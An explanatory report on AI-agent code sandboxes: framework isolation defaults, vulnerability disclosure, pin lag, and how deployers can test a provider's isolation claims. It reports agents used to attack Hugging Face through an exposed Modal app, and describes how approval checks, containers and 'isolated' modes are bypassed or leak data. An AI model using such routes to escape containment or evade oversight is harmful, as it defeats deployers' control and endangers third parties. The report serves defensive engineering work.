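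The framework also suggests an image. One of Nous Research's examples uses another publisher's image and identifies it by a tag, a label that the publisher can later attach to different contents. Narasimha's Kubernetes example identifies the image by a digest, a fingerprint of its exact contents, so a later download cannot silently fetch different ones.

By default, Hermes does not share the folder the user starts it from, and it keeps the host's credentials out of the container unless the deployer or a skill declares them. A skill is an add-on package of instructions and scripts. It can list the credentials it requires, and Hermes automatically forwards any that exist to Docker or Modal. Hermes refuses to forward its most sensitive secrets this way, such as the keys for model providers, but a deployer who loads a skill may still give generated code other credentials without editing the sandbox's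 settings.

The sample Docker configuration in the documentation goes further by forwarding a GitHub token, sharing two host folders and putting the container on the host's network. Nous Research presumably meant to illustrate the available options, but a reader who copied the whole sample would lose much of the separation between container and host. Deployers can also add their own Docker flags, which come after Hermes's defaults and can override them. Nous Research warns that some of these flags silently weaken isolation.

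The framework also decides when to clean up. By default, Hermes starts one long-lived Docker container for all sessions and leaves it running when the user quits. Files, installed packages and background programs carry over, so a later session can read a spreadsheet that an earlier one left behind. This is convenient for one person working alone, but it is hard to reconcile with Nous Research's security guide, which lists "cross-session isolation" as a protection and states that sessions cannot access each other's data.

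A deployer can change one setting to give each session its own container, which Hermes removes when the session closes or has been idle for long enough. Nous Research recommends this mode when the sandbox has to keep conversations separate. Helper agents that a session starts still share its container.

When the sandbox won't start, a framework can return an error or run the command on the host. Running it on the host keeps the agent working but removes the boundary, and the user may not notice. Deployers can check any framework for this fallback by stopping Docker and asking the agent to print the machine's name.

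### The boundary Hermes relies on

Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy* describes the operating system as the only security boundary against a hostile model. Under the policy, approval prompts and scanners help catch an agent's mistakes but do not count as containment, because an attacker who influences the model's output can find a way around them. This account follows an unofficial copy from July 2026 and should be checked against the original in the project's GitHub repository.

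Nous Research supports two ways of using the operating system's protection. In the narrower one, terminal-backend isolation, only shell commands and file operations run in the sandbox. The agent's main program, its plugins and the helper programs that connect it to other services all run outside. Nous Research considers this suitable when the concern is a destructive command and the deployer is otherwise trusted.

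The alternative is to put the whole agent inside a sandbox. Nous Research calls this the supported arrangement for production use, and for any agent that reads material its operator doesn't control, such as web pages or incoming email. Such material seems to include a spreadsheet from an outside supplier.

The project's security guide instead recommends the Docker, Modal, Daytona or Vercel backend for production deployments that connect Hermes to messaging services, and its checklist tells deployers to select a container backend. A deployer could complete the checklist and still run a production service in a setup that the policy does not support.

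The documents also conflict on where scripts run. According to the July policy, the tool that executes scripts runs them as ordinary programs on the host, even when the terminal backend is a container, but according to the configuration page, the same tool runs them in the container. Hermes may have changed since July, but if the policy is still accurate, a sales script run with that tool would not be sandboxed. Running a harmless script that prints the machine's name would show which description is correct for a particular installation.

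Putting the whole agent in a container can expose its API keys to the code it generates. The official image described in Nous Research's *Hermes Docker Setup* stores all the agent's data, including the keys, in one folder shared from the host, and generated code running under the same account can read them. Terminal-backend isolation keeps the keys outside the sandbox by default, so a deployer who switches from it to the official image gains protection for the host but loses some for the keys. NVIDIA's OpenShell, the other product that Nous Research supports for wrapping the whole agent, avoids this problem by supplying credentials from a separate store, so they never reach the sandbox's file system.

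### Which reports Nous Research accepts

Nous Research accepts reports of an escape from either arrangement. It defines an escape as attacker-controlled code reaching something the arrangement was supposed to confine. It also accepts reports of credentials leaking through a mechanism that should have protected them, and of Hermes behaving differently from its documentation.

It does not count any of the following as a vulnerability on its own: prompt injection, a bypass of the approval check, or a sandbox allowing what its settings permit. For example, it excludes reports that commands reach the host under the local backend, or that scripts do so when only the terminal is sandboxed. However, a user who relied on the configuration page could reasonably say that the scripts' behaviour departs from the documentation.

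The policy has no clause redirecting reports of faults in a provider's software to that software's developers. Read literally, it covers an escape from the Docker backend through a Linux kernel flaw, although Nous Research could do little except warn users or change Hermes's defaults. This looks more like a drafting gap than a promise to deal with kernel flaws. Anyone reporting such a flaw should report it to the kernel's developers, and also to Nous Research if a Hermes setting made it reachable.

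The scope of Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy* (2026) appears to have narrowed during the year. In an unofficial copy from April, the example of an affected component was a range of lines in the file containing the approval check. By July, the example was a generic file name, and bypasses of the approval check were out of scope. Nous Research still welcomes reports of them as ordinary bugs.

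A framework can also have its own sandbox flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2026-9368* (2026) describes a flaw in the way Hermes's script tool handled environment variables, the settings a program inherits when it starts. No sandbox provider could have repaired that code. GitLab's record also says the vendor did not respond when contacted early about the disclosure, but Mend.io's *CVE-2026-9368* (2026) lists version 2026.4.23 as fixed.

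Responsibility can also move from the deployer to the framework. The July policy treats exposing Hermes to the public internet without authentication as the deployer's mistake. But in June 2026, attackers found exposed Hermes dashboards and used them to make agents install a back door. Nous Research then required a login for any dashboard that other machines can reach, and disabled the option to turn the login off. Although each deployer could have protected its own dashboard, only the maintainers could remove the unsafe option for everyone.

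### How other projects divide the work

Anthropic's guidance for its Agent SDK describes the isolation options and leaves the choice to the deployer. Each option encloses the whole agent, as Hermes's broader arrangement does. Anthropic rates a container's strength as dependent on its setup, and rates gVisor and virtual machines "excellent" only "with correct setup", so the ratings are of limited use to a deployer who cannot see how a hosted provider has configured the isolation.

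Anthropic also supplies its own lightweight sandbox, which restricts file and network access but shares the host's kernel. Its proxy approves a destination by the name the program gives and does not inspect encrypted traffic, so code may be able to disguise where it is connecting. Anthropic acknowledges this and recommends that deployers who need a stronger guarantee use a proxy that decrypts traffic. Anyone who uses this sandbox with the Agent SDK depends on Anthropic for both the framework and the isolation software, and can report problems with either to the same place.

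OpenAI's Agents SDK separates the two jobs more sharply, since it leaves isolation to whichever provider the developer names. If that provider's boundary fails, the deployer can switch to another without rewriting the agent. However, the deployer must itself compare how well the providers isolate code.

With Kubernetes's Agent Sandbox project, a platform team describes each sandbox in a configuration file, where it can choose the isolation runtime. The project's controller, a program that runs in the cluster, then creates the sandbox. Narasimha's example specifies gVisor for Google's managed Kubernetes service and notes the equivalent name for Kata on Microsoft's. If the runtime field is blank, Kubernetes uses the cluster's default, which is usually a standard container. If the field names a runtime that the cluster doesn't have, the sandbox fails to start instead of starting with weaker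 isolation.

Reviewers and automated policies can check that field before anything runs, which is harder when the choice of engine is only implied by a provider's name. But the controller cannot strengthen a weak engine. Narasimha's design assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent, but how far it trusts the host's kernel and container runtime depends on the selected engine. Someone else has to justify that trust, typically the cloud company for a managed cluster and the employer's platform team for a self-run one.

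NVIDIA argues that deployers can choose models, frameworks and sandboxes separately only if the sandbox's guarantees hold whatever runs inside it. NVIDIA's OpenShell therefore creates the boundary before the agent starts. If the agent launches helper agents, each gets a sandbox with limits it cannot exceed. NemoClaw, the NVIDIA software that sets up agents in OpenShell, fixes some controls when it creates a sandbox and requires a restart to change them. NVIDIA is promoting its own products, but the principle is sound because a mistake in the framework is then less likely to weaken the boundary. Whoever writes the sandbox's policy can still make it too permissive.

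### Where the cloud comparison fails

Cloud companies already divide security duties with their customers under the shared-responsibility model. The provider secures the buildings, hardware and virtualization, and the customer secures what it runs on them. The division depends on the service. A customer who rents a virtual machine has to update its operating system, while the provider updates the one under a managed database.

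A deployer who runs Docker on its own server has to patch the kernel and runc. With a hosted microVM, the sandbox provider is responsible for patching the host kernel and the virtual machine monitor (VMM). The deployer still decides which data and keys the code receives and which network destinations it can reach.

The model works best when a customer deals directly with the company that operates the host, but agent deployments often involve an intermediary. For instance, Vercel has to patch the host's kernel on the servers it rents from Amazon. Vercel's customers depend on that patch but aren't party to the agreement between Vercel and Amazon, so they can only ask Vercel which responsibilities it has accepted.

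A framework between the provider and the customer causes a different problem, because it writes settings that the shared-responsibility model assigns to the customer. In the SharedRoot case, Anthropic's software created Claude Cowork's hidden share of the Mac's file system, but the user would have been blamed for it under a rule that makes customers responsible for their configuration. The deployer of an open-source framework may not even have a supplier to hold to account, since the usual licences offer the software without warranty.

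Someone other than the framework, provider or deployer can also bear the loss. A Modal customer left its application open to the internet, and OpenAI's agents used it to attack Hugging Face, which had no control over Modal or the customer.

### Six faults

The table shows how responsibility is divided for six common faults. "Host operator" means the sandbox provider when the service is hosted, and the deployer when the deployer runs the sandbox on its own machine.

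| Fault | Who can fix it | Who should receive the report | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in the host's kernel | Kernel developers write the patch, and the host operator installs it | The kernel's security team, and the provider if the fault appeared on its service | The deployer, and every other tenant on the host |
| Bug in the runtime, such as runc or Firecracker | The runtime's maintainers write the patch, and the host operator installs it | The runtime's maintainers | The deployer, and other tenants if the code reaches the host |
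| Provider's privileged default | The provider | The provider | The deployer, and other tenants on a shared host |
| Framework's unsafe mount | The framework's maintainers, or the deployer if a setting can override it | The framework's maintainers | The owner of the exposed files, usually the deployer or its employee |
| Deployer's over-broad key | The deployer, by revoking the key and issuing a narrower one | The deployer | The deployer, and anyone whose data the key opens |
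| Failure to clean up | The framework if it never requests deletion, the provider if it fails to carry out the request, or the deployer if it chose to keep the sandbox | Whichever of them failed to act | The client whose data remains, and the deployer if it pays for idle sandboxes |

With a hosted service, the customer bears losses from the first three faults but cannot fix them. It can put less of value in the sandbox or choose another provider. The provider may lose business after an escape, but it does not automatically have to pay for the customer's stolen data unless its contract requires it.

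The row on privileged defaults applies to the self-hosted version of Daytona that researchers examined in May 2026. Reporting the problem to runc's developers would only have delayed the fix.

Clean-up is the hardest responsibility to assign in advance. The Hermes framework labels its Docker containers and removes abandoned ones only when it next starts, so a container can remain until someone restarts Hermes. A hosted provider can set its own time limit, which applies even if the framework has crashed. The deployer's settings also affect clean-up, because the setting that preserves an employee's work between sessions also preserves any spreadsheet left in the container.

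To use the table, the reporter also has to know which component failed. Even specialists can get this wrong. Vercel's chief executive, for example, at first blamed KVM for PwnEscape. A reporter who is unsure should start with the host operator, who has the logs and can move or stop the affected sandboxes while others look for the cause.

### Whether a framework should drop its own checks

Hermes relies on a container or hosted sandbox for isolation, and also skips its own dangerous-command checks when using one, on the grounds that commands there cannot harm the host. Nous Research's *Running Hermes on a Personal or Work Machine* describes such checks as protection against an agent that is honest but mistaken, and tells anyone who needs containment to use an isolated backend.

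There is a good case for this. Nous Research cannot repair Docker's code or Modal's kernel, and a list of forbidden commands would not stop an attacker who had a working exploit for either. The checks are also inconvenient. Hermes includes a tool that searches a user's past approvals and proposes permanent ones, because people otherwise answer the same prompts session after session. When an agent runs overnight, nobody is there to answer them. If a container holds only a copy of the spreadsheet, a prompt before deleting that copy protects very little.

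The objection is that Hermes skips its checks without knowing how strong the boundary is. Its documented rule depends on which backend the deployer selected, so a container weakened by extra Docker flags gets the same exemption as a strict one. The configuration page describes Docker containers, Daytona's containers and Vercel's microVMs as "full" isolation, although the first two normally share a kernel with their host. Hermes could not fix Daytona's privileged default, but skipping its checks there would have left the deployer relying on that default alone.

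This part of the objection is weaker than it first appears, because the checks would have done little to stop an attacker able to exploit a privileged container. Nous Research itself expects a determined attacker to defeat them. The checks would mostly have caught accidents, and the container handles accidents inside it better than it handles anything else.

A more serious problem is that some of the patterns concern harm outside the sandbox. Nous Research's published list includes commands that delete database tables, uploads that contain a password or key, and instructions to a Docker service on another machine. A container with network access and the right credentials allows all of these even when its isolation engine works perfectly. The host may be safe, but the company can still lose its database. The checks were meant to catch ordinary mistakes like these by a non-malicious agent.

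The documentation can also mislead users. Its suggested "cautious" configuration combines the Docker backend with manual approval, and according to a comment in the file, users will see every flagged command. But Hermes skips the check in Docker, so users would not see approval prompts for shell commands.

Running the whole agent in a container avoids this trade. If Hermes uses its local backend inside that container, the checks remain active, and the July policy describes them as protection against accidents on top of a real boundary. Anthropic's guidance likewise presents isolation as an addition to its tools' permission rules. Both suggest that a framework can delegate isolation without giving up its own checks.

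A better rule for Hermes would separate the patterns by what they put at risk. Hermes could stop prompting the user about files that exist only in the container and keep prompting about databases, uploads and other machines. It could also inspect the container's settings before dropping any prompts. Docker recommends rejecting privileged containers, host folders and unrestricted host sockets unless a task explicitly requires them. A framework that starts its own containers can check for all three, but it cannot inspect a hosted provider's kernel in the same way.

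Deployers can restore part of the protection. Hermes applies a deployer's own list of forbidden commands on every backend, including containers, before it considers any exemption. A rule could, for example, block forced changes to a shared code repository. Nous Research warns that such rules match the text of a command and can miss the same operation inside a script. For the sales spreadsheet, the deployer would get more protection by leaving out the database key and turning off the network.

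## How vulnerabilities and fixes reach the deployer

When the maintainers of an isolation engine fix a flaw, the fix reaches the machine that runs the sales script only after everyone between them and the deployer has passed it on. Attackers can read the announcement the day it appears, so a sandbox that still runs the old version then becomes easier to attack.

### From a private report to a replaced sandbox

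CVE-2026-45782, the fault in Cloud Hypervisor's virtual disk, took a fairly typical route. A member of the Qubes OS security team found it in a manual audit and reported it to the project. Cloud Hypervisor's developers might have found it themselves with fuzzers, programs that feed a component large numbers of odd inputs to make it fail. They maintain 18, and one covers the faulty disk code. But Andronchik and Lokhmakov report that the project's routine checks compiled the fuzzers without ever running them.

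An engineer at Meta wrote the fix. GitHub, which issues CVE numbers for many open-source projects, reserved one on 13 May 2026, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-45782* (2026). The next evening, the project published its advisory and released two corrected versions, 51.2 and 52.0, within an hour of each other. Anyone could then compare the old and new code to see the flaw.

Products built on Cloud Hypervisor then had to adopt one of those versions. The installation script of arrakis, a microVM product, pins Cloud Hypervisor to one exact version. The arrakis maintainers have to change the pinned version, test the result and release it, and each operator then has to install the release. In a hosted service, the provider does all of this.

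If an agent framework only sends commands to a hosted microVM, the provider can replace the VMM without any change to the framework. But a framework that supplies a container image has to publish a new one when software in the image is faulty. Operators who identify the image by its digest must then update the digest, because the old one will always fetch the faulty image.

Finally, the operator has to replace the sandboxes that are already running. A VMM that started before the update keeps running the old code until it stops, even if it belongs to an idle sandbox in a pre-warmed pool. Restoring a snapshot (a saved copy of a guest's memory) also restores the guest kernel that was running when the provider took the snapshot. A sandbox that an employee keeps open for weeks to preserve work may therefore still have a known flaw.

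Deployers can also learn of the flaw late. OSV's *CVE-2026-45782* (2026) shows that the CVE record became public on 9 June, 26 days after the project published its advisory on 14 May. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) received the record that evening, but NVD's *CVE-2026-45782* carries a notice that further analysis is not a priority. That analysis usually adds a list of affected versions, which scanning software can match against what a company has installed. A deployer who relied on such a scanner instead of following the project's advisories might have heard about the flaw almost four weeks late, or not at all.

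Andronchik and Lokhmakov had similar trouble compiling their vulnerability counts. They chose OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, as their main source, but their searches there returned nothing for Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor, libkrun or gVisor, even though three of those four engines had published CVEs.

### Disclosure and the meaning of "zero days to patch"

Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately, and both sides keep it secret until the maintainers have a fix ready. Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor have handled all their published flaws this way, and runc has handled all but one this way. Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor always released the advisory and the corrected version on the same day, so Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured their time to patch as zero days.

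This zero doesn't measure how quickly maintainers worked, because a fix that took two days and one that took a year would both score zero if the maintainers held back the advisory until the release. Andronchik and Lokhmakov recognise this and read the figure as a sign of an orderly process. A deployer might want to know how long it took to get from the private report to the fix, but the date of the report is rarely public. CVE records are little help. MITRE's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), the record for the flaw in Firecracker's jailer, shows that Amazon published the details within 14 minutes of reserving the number. The record already names the corrected versions, so the work on them must have begun earlier.

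The release notes for Firecracker 1.14.4 show how a secret fix looks from outside. This version corrected CVE-2026-5747, the flaw in Firecracker's optional PCI support. The entry describes the fix as enforcing the proper start-up sequence for devices connected through PCI and does not mention a vulnerability. It has "#XXXX" instead of the usual number linking to the developers' discussion, presumably because that discussion was private. Someone who read only this entry would have had little reason to update quickly, and would have learned of the urgency from the advisory that AWS published on 7 April.

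gVisor's maintainers have usually released the fix first and disclosed the flaw much later. For its four most recent CVEs, the corrected release came out 165, 370, 445 and 458 days before the disclosure. An operator who always ran the latest release had every fix before the public knew there was a problem. The practice is common outside sandboxing too. Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite work by Heng and colleagues on 312 vulnerabilities in Java software, in which the fix came first in about 86% of cases, though they warn against applying that figure to isolation engines.

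They also call gVisor's approach a strict improvement on coordinated disclosure for operators, but that is true only for operators who update continually. An operator who stays on an older release because it works gets no warning for months, while attackers can study the corrected code. The developers labelled one of these fixes "cryptographically secure RNG" (random number generator), which suggests that the earlier random numbers were weak. The fix was incomplete, since the maintainers extended it to five more parts of the code in April 2026.

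Sometimes a flaw becomes public before any fix exists. Among runc's disclosures, this happened only with CVE-2023-27561, which reintroduced an older flaw that was already public. The fixed release came 26 days after disclosure. PwnEscape also became public before its fix reached the main Linux code. Until a fix is available, an operator can only turn off the affected feature, filter what reaches it, or move sensitive work elsewhere.

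### The public exposure window

For a deployer, a more useful measure than time to patch is the public exposure window:

exposure window = max(0, date the deployment receives the fix − date the flaw became public)

The minimum is zero because a deployment that updates before disclosure never runs the vulnerable version while the flaw is public. If the fix hasn't arrived yet, the window is measured to the current date and is still growing. A deployment counts as having received the fix when its last vulnerable sandbox stops, which may be well after the provider announces an update.

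On 21 May 2026, arrakis still used Cloud Hypervisor 44.0, a version with both of that year's Cloud Hypervisor flaws. The Cloud Hypervisor project fixed and disclosed CVE-2026-27211, which could expose files on the host, on 20 February, and fixed CVE-2026-45782 on 14 May. arrakis had therefore carried at least one publicly known flaw for 90 days and two for the last seven.

The result depends on which date counts as public. NVD's *CVE-2026-27211* (2026) gives 21 February for the earlier flaw, which would shorten its window to 89 days. The choice matters far more for the later flaw, whose CVE record did not appear until June. Counted from that record, its window had not opened by 21 May, although the advisory had been available for a week. The earliest public advisory or release that reveals the flaw is the better starting point, since attackers can use that information before the database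 entry appears.

A long window does not prove that a particular installation was exploitable. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-27211* (2026), the February flaw affects only deployments where the guest can change the disk image or the image comes from an untrusted source. The flaw can expose only files that the VMM has permission to access. This limit gave arrakis little protection because its VMM ran as root with every capability. An operator could have reduced the risk without upgrading by turning on Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts which files a program can open.

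Vulnerability scores can suggest conflicting levels of urgency. For the February flaw, the record that GCVE reproduces includes NVD's own severity score of 10, the maximum, and an EPSS estimate of about 0.06% as of 9 June. EPSS is a statistical model that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw anywhere on the internet in the next 30 days. An operator who runs untrusted code on a host therefore has good reason to give the severity score more weight.

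A sandbox may have been vulnerable even if its window was zero. The May flaw had been in Cloud Hypervisor since version 21.0, and somebody could have found and used it privately long before the advisory.

### Pin lag in five products

Pin lag, the time a product keeps using an old version of its engine after a newer one is out, explains most of the differences in exposure that Andronchik and Lokhmakov found. The engines' maintainers published fixes within 26 days of disclosure. Some products took far longer to pass fixes on, and one Linux distributor had decided not to.

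| Product | Verdict | Engine version on 21 May 2026 | Published flaws still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | Frozen | Cloud Hypervisor 44.0 | Two, for 90 and 7 days |
| E2B, self-hosted | Frozen | Firecracker 1.14.1 | CVE-2026-5747, for 44 days |
| E2B, hosted | Opaque | Not publicly visible | Impossible to calculate |
| microsandbox | Current | libkrun, updated every one to three months | No published CVE to count from |
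| gVisor | Current | Latest release | None found |
| Daytona, default installation | Current | runc 1.3.5, supplied with Docker | None of the runc flaws from the previous two years |

These results describe a single day, and any of the products may have changed its version since.

arrakis's developers chose version 44.0 on 4 February 2025, 471 days earlier. Strictly, the pin lag is somewhat shorter, because it began only when version 45.0 came out. For the first 381 of those days, the old version had no published CVE against it, so a long lag may appear to do no harm. Then two flaws became public within three months. Cloud Hypervisor had made 12 releases in the meantime, and the fixes were in versions 50.1 and 51.2. Unless arrakis's developers adapted the fixes to the old code themselves, they would have had to adopt several major versions at once, with more to test and more that could break.

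Andronchik and Lokhmakov also say that E2B's self-hosted product had used Firecracker 1.14.1 by default since 17 April 2025. That date cannot be right, because Firecracker 1.14.0 came out around 18 December 2025, according to a release tracker, and MITRE lists 1.14.1 as the fix for a flaw in 1.14.0. The default was therefore at most about five months old on 21 May 2026. The April date may belong to an earlier version of the setting.

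The 44 days for CVE-2026-5747 are counted from the 7 April advisory, so they don't depend on when E2B chose the version. They matter only for installations with Firecracker's PCI option turned on.

The corrected date also weakens the case for calling E2B "frozen". microsandbox is classed as current even though it can go up to three months between updates. A serious flaw disclosed just after one of those updates could stay unpatched for about as long as arrakis's did, unless the developers released a fix early. On this evidence, E2B's practice is much closer to microsandbox's than the labels suggest.

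E2B builds its own copies of Firecracker, so its version numbers are harder to interpret. In May it published two newer builds of 1.14.1, but the default setting did not use them. One fixed a fault in saving and restoring sandboxes, not a published vulnerability. Andronchik and Lokhmakov list the contents of the other as unknown, yet they also say that neither build contains the fix for CVE-2026-5747. They were unsure whether the default build had the fix for the jailer flaw. Version 1.14.1 includes that fix, so the default build should have it if E2B really started from that version.

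"Opaque" means that outsiders cannot see which version E2B's hosted service runs. The study gives this a failing grade for patching because customers cannot verify that fixes arrive, but the service may still be up to date. A hosted provider controls every machine and can update them all in a day, so its customers may be better protected than people who run the same software themselves, though the self-hosted default does not show whether they are.

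Daytona's result depends on how the operator installs Daytona. Its standard instructions use Docker's own packages, which have included the November 2025 runc fixes since Docker 29.0.0. Ubuntu left the fixes out of its ordinary runc package but published them for its separate snap package. The ordinary package had also lacked the fix for an earlier flaw, CVE-2024-45310, for more than 625 days. A previous version of the study assumed that Daytona used Ubuntu's package and marked Daytona "won't fix". Because of that error and the impossible date for E2B, the pin-lag figures are best treated as a starting point for checking a product.

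The strength of a product's isolation doesn't predict how well it handles updates. arrakis, which uses a microVM, was missing two fixes, while Daytona, whose containers share the host's kernel, had current versions of runc. Up-to-date packages didn't address Daytona's use of privileged mode, though.

### Fixes without a CVE and reports that vendors set aside

The vendor often decides whether a flaw gets a CVE number. Amazon issues numbers for Firecracker, Google for gVisor, and GitHub for projects such as Cloud Hypervisor that ask it to. The Linux kernel's developers issue thousands of them. Differences in CVE counts can therefore reflect how projects assign numbers more than how secure their code is.

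Firecracker 1.14.4 appears to fix a vulnerability that has no CVE number. According to the release notes, a guest could previously make Firecracker set aside more of the host's memory than it should, and the new version limits the amount. The excess could have affected other tenants on a shared host. The only recent Firecracker CVEs that Andronchik and Lokhmakov found were for the PCI and jailer flaws. A scanner that checks for known CVEs would not report a flaw without a number. A flaw in a hosted service may also have no CVE number, since customers have no version of their own to update.

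Pillar Security's overview of its coding-tool research shows how differently vendors can treat related reports. Cohen and colleagues list these decisions as of 20 July 2026:

| Product and component | Vendor's decision | CVE status |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, automatic project commands | Fixed in 3.0.0 | CVE-2026-48124 |
| Cursor, Git settings | Fixed in 3.0.0 | Awaiting a number |
| Cursor, Python environment | Fixed | Advisory, no number listed |
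| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI, access to Docker | Fixed | One advisory, no number listed |
| Codex CLI, list of safe commands | Fixed in 0.95.0, with a reward for a high-severity flaw | Awaiting a number |
| Antigravity, macOS sandbox rules | Valid, but downgraded | None listed |
| Antigravity, project task settings | Valid, but downgraded | None listed |

Cursor fixed two of these flaws in version 3.0.0, but only one had a CVE number, so someone who searched a CVE database for Cursor would have found only that one. The Codex flaw still had no CVE number after the fix, despite its high severity. Cohen and colleagues give no reason for either delay. The single advisory on Docker access covers three companies' products, so a user of one of them would also need to check that vendor's release notes.

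Google downgraded both Antigravity reports because it considered the flaws difficult to exploit. For the macOS rules, it explained that an attacker would have to deceive the user or get the user to trust a project containing hidden instructions. That is a reasonable obstacle when a developer works only on familiar code, but a much smaller one when an agent is used to examine strangers' projects, as coding agents ordinarily are. Google also praised the quality of both reports, so it apparently accepted that the flaws were real and disagreed about their urgency.

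Vendors rejected none of the seven reports as outside their security model, the list of things the product is supposed to prevent. Such rejections do happen, however. Anthropic closed the SharedRoot report as "informative", and the maintainers of OpenClaw and Hermes Agent exclude prompt injection by itself. A vendor may still change a behaviour it excludes, but the deployer should not expect an advisory or a date for the change. If the behaviour matters, the deployer has to prevent it another way, such as by limiting what the sandbox can access.

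Researchers make similar judgements about what to report privately. Andronchik and Lokhmakov decided that E2B's old Firecracker version and Daytona's privileged mode needed no embargo, because anyone could already see both in public code. They planned to tell arrakis's developers before publication that guests could reach KVM, but set no embargo because they had not built an attack. A product's developers may therefore learn of an unsafe default or an old version at the same time as everyone else.

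### What a provider's disclosure policy settles

A disclosure policy sets out how researchers can report a flaw and what the provider will do in return. A sandbox provider's policy should state whether it covers unsafe defaults as well as escapes, whom to contact and how soon someone will reply. It should also state whether the provider publishes advisories, how it notifies customers and whether it pays rewards.

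Safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. It matters especially for hosted sandboxes, because testing the boundary means attacking a machine that may hold other customers' work. An attempt can crash the machine, as happened in the PwnEscape tests. A good policy would say what researchers may test in production and when they should stop, and might offer a separate machine for riskier work.

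Five providers' actions in 2026 give some idea of their practice but do not replace written terms. The last column lists what a deployer would still need to find in each provider's policy.

| Provider | What it did in 2026 | What the written terms need to settle |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | Told customers that Copy Fail did not affect its sandboxes, and why | Whether it also tells customers when a flaw does affect them, and how soon |
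| Modal | Said that a customer's open application had failed, not its platform | Whether outsiders can report a customer's exposed sandbox, and who will stop it |
| Daytona | Moved its code into private repositories | Whether an unsafe default such as privileged mode counts as a vulnerability |
| Vercel | Offered rewards for escapes from its Sandbox service and paid $50,000 for PwnEscape | Whether the reward and the permission to test continue after that offer |
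| Docker | Fixed the credential flaw in Docker Sandboxes, which has a CVE number | Whether it contacts users who need to replace their keys |

Vercel's payment is the clearest evidence that a provider was willing to have outsiders attack its boundary. The finding also helped people who had never used Vercel, because the flaw was in Linux. But other operators had to wait for a fix from their Linux distributors, so a reward doesn't guarantee a quick repair.

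Now that Daytona has made its code private, customers depend more on what the company chooses to announce, including whether it has removed an unsafe default.

Notifying customers matters most when they still have to act after the provider's update. If a host kernel flaw affects a hosted service, the provider can install the fix and restart the machines without the customer's help. But if the flaw may have exposed credentials, only the customer can decide which keys to replace, and a short line in the release notes is easy to miss. For the employer with the sales spreadsheet, a useful notice would give the dates of the exposure, the sandboxes involved and the kinds of data that other tenants could have read.

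## How to evaluate a sandbox provider's guarantees

A specific claim about a sandbox is much easier for a customer to test than a claim that it is "secure". The security newsletter tl;dr sec reports that AWS described one mode of its Code Interpreter service as "complete isolation with no external access", but a researcher found that code in this mode could still look up public domain names and use the lookups to send data out. AWS decided to correct the description rather than change the service. Customers who had chosen the mode because of the old wording then had to decide whether its actual behaviour was good enough for them.

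### Turning a promise into questions

To test the word "isolated", a customer needs to know which engine separates the code from the host, which version the provider runs, and who else uses the same host. It also needs to know what the sandbox allows by default, where the general description does not apply, and what the provider owes if isolation fails. An invented but checkable answer might read:

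> Every sandbox runs in its own Firecracker microVM, started by the jailer. We install security fixes for Firecracker and the host kernel within seven days. Customers share hosts. Outgoing network access is off until you enable it. GPU sandboxes use gVisor instead. If another customer may have reached your data, we will tell you within 72 hours, and we accept liability up to a stated sum.

Any sentence in that answer could be false, and a customer could check some of them in minutes. The sentence about GPUs is easy to leave out. A provider's usual engine may not support every workload, so some sandboxes may run behind a different boundary from the one described on the product page. Custom images, preview features and self-hosted versions can also be exceptions.

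The answer to the question about versions should be a date, because "we patch promptly" is as hard to test as "secure". A customer could ask when the provider finished installing the fix for PwnEscape, the 2026 flaw in the Linux kernel's networking code, on all its hosts. A provider that keeps track of its machines should be able to give that date.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The table runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest on whether a boundary works as described.

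| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing statement | What the provider is willing to claim in public | Nearly every technical detail |
| Technical documentation | The intended design and the default settings | Whether the running service matches them |
| Contract | What the provider must do or pay | Whether the boundary holds |
| Audit | Whether the company follows its own stated procedures | Resistance to escape, unless a procedure tests it |
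| Independent penetration test | What a skilled team found in a limited time | What the team missed or was not allowed to attack |
| Public fuzzing | That somebody keeps searching a component for faults | Unsafe settings, and code the fuzzer never reaches |
| Bounty or challenge | What outsiders found when offered money to attack the service | Flaws that nobody found or chose to report |
| Repeatable measurement | Whether one property holds in one version | Every property that nobody measured |

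The ranking of evidence depends on the question. A contract is the best evidence of what a customer can recover after a breach, but poor evidence of whether a breach will happen. A measurement can establish whether a container runs in privileged mode, but a well-paid challenge is more likely to find an unknown kernel flaw.

Penetration tests vary widely, so a provider's summary may be of little use without the scope. A customer should ask whether the testers started with root access inside a sandbox and tried to reach the host or another tenant. A test of only the provider's website and API may be thorough without testing the sandbox boundary.

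Bug bounty rules can reveal where a provider draws its sandbox boundary, because the company has to define that boundary before it can decide what to pay for. Willison described OpenAI's rules in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* in 2024. They excluded running code inside its Python sandbox, since that was the product's purpose, and specified which kernel version would show that researchers were still inside. Willison found this description much more useful than OpenAI's official documentation.

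### Audits and contracts

Many business customers ask a provider for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm assesses the company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report always covers security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or the accuracy of its processing. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

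The criteria let a sandbox provider choose its own controls, such as a review of every code change, two-factor login for staff and a yearly penetration test. The auditor then checks records of these activities, for example by picking some code changes and looking for their reviews, but doesn't have to attempt an escape. A provider could therefore receive a favourable report while running its sandboxes in privileged mode, if none of its listed controls forbade it.

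The details of an audit report are worth reading because the system description may cover a provider's older hosting product and leave out its new sandbox service. Auditors also list the cases where a control failed. The report may exclude controls that belong to a supplier, such as the cloud company that owns the servers, and it lists the duties the provider assumes its customers will perform.

SOC 2 is better suited to another kind of failure, such as Vercel's April 2026 breach. According to ITPro's *Everything we know about the Vercel data breach so far*, attackers compromised Context.ai, an AI tool that a Vercel employee used, and through it took over the employee's Google Workspace account. From there they reached some customers' environment variables that Vercel's system had not marked as sensitive. Developers often keep keys in environment variables. The attackers did not need a flaw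 in Firecracker. SOC 2 audits commonly examine staff accounts, suppliers and access to customer data, though a clean report would not have guaranteed that Vercel caught this attack.

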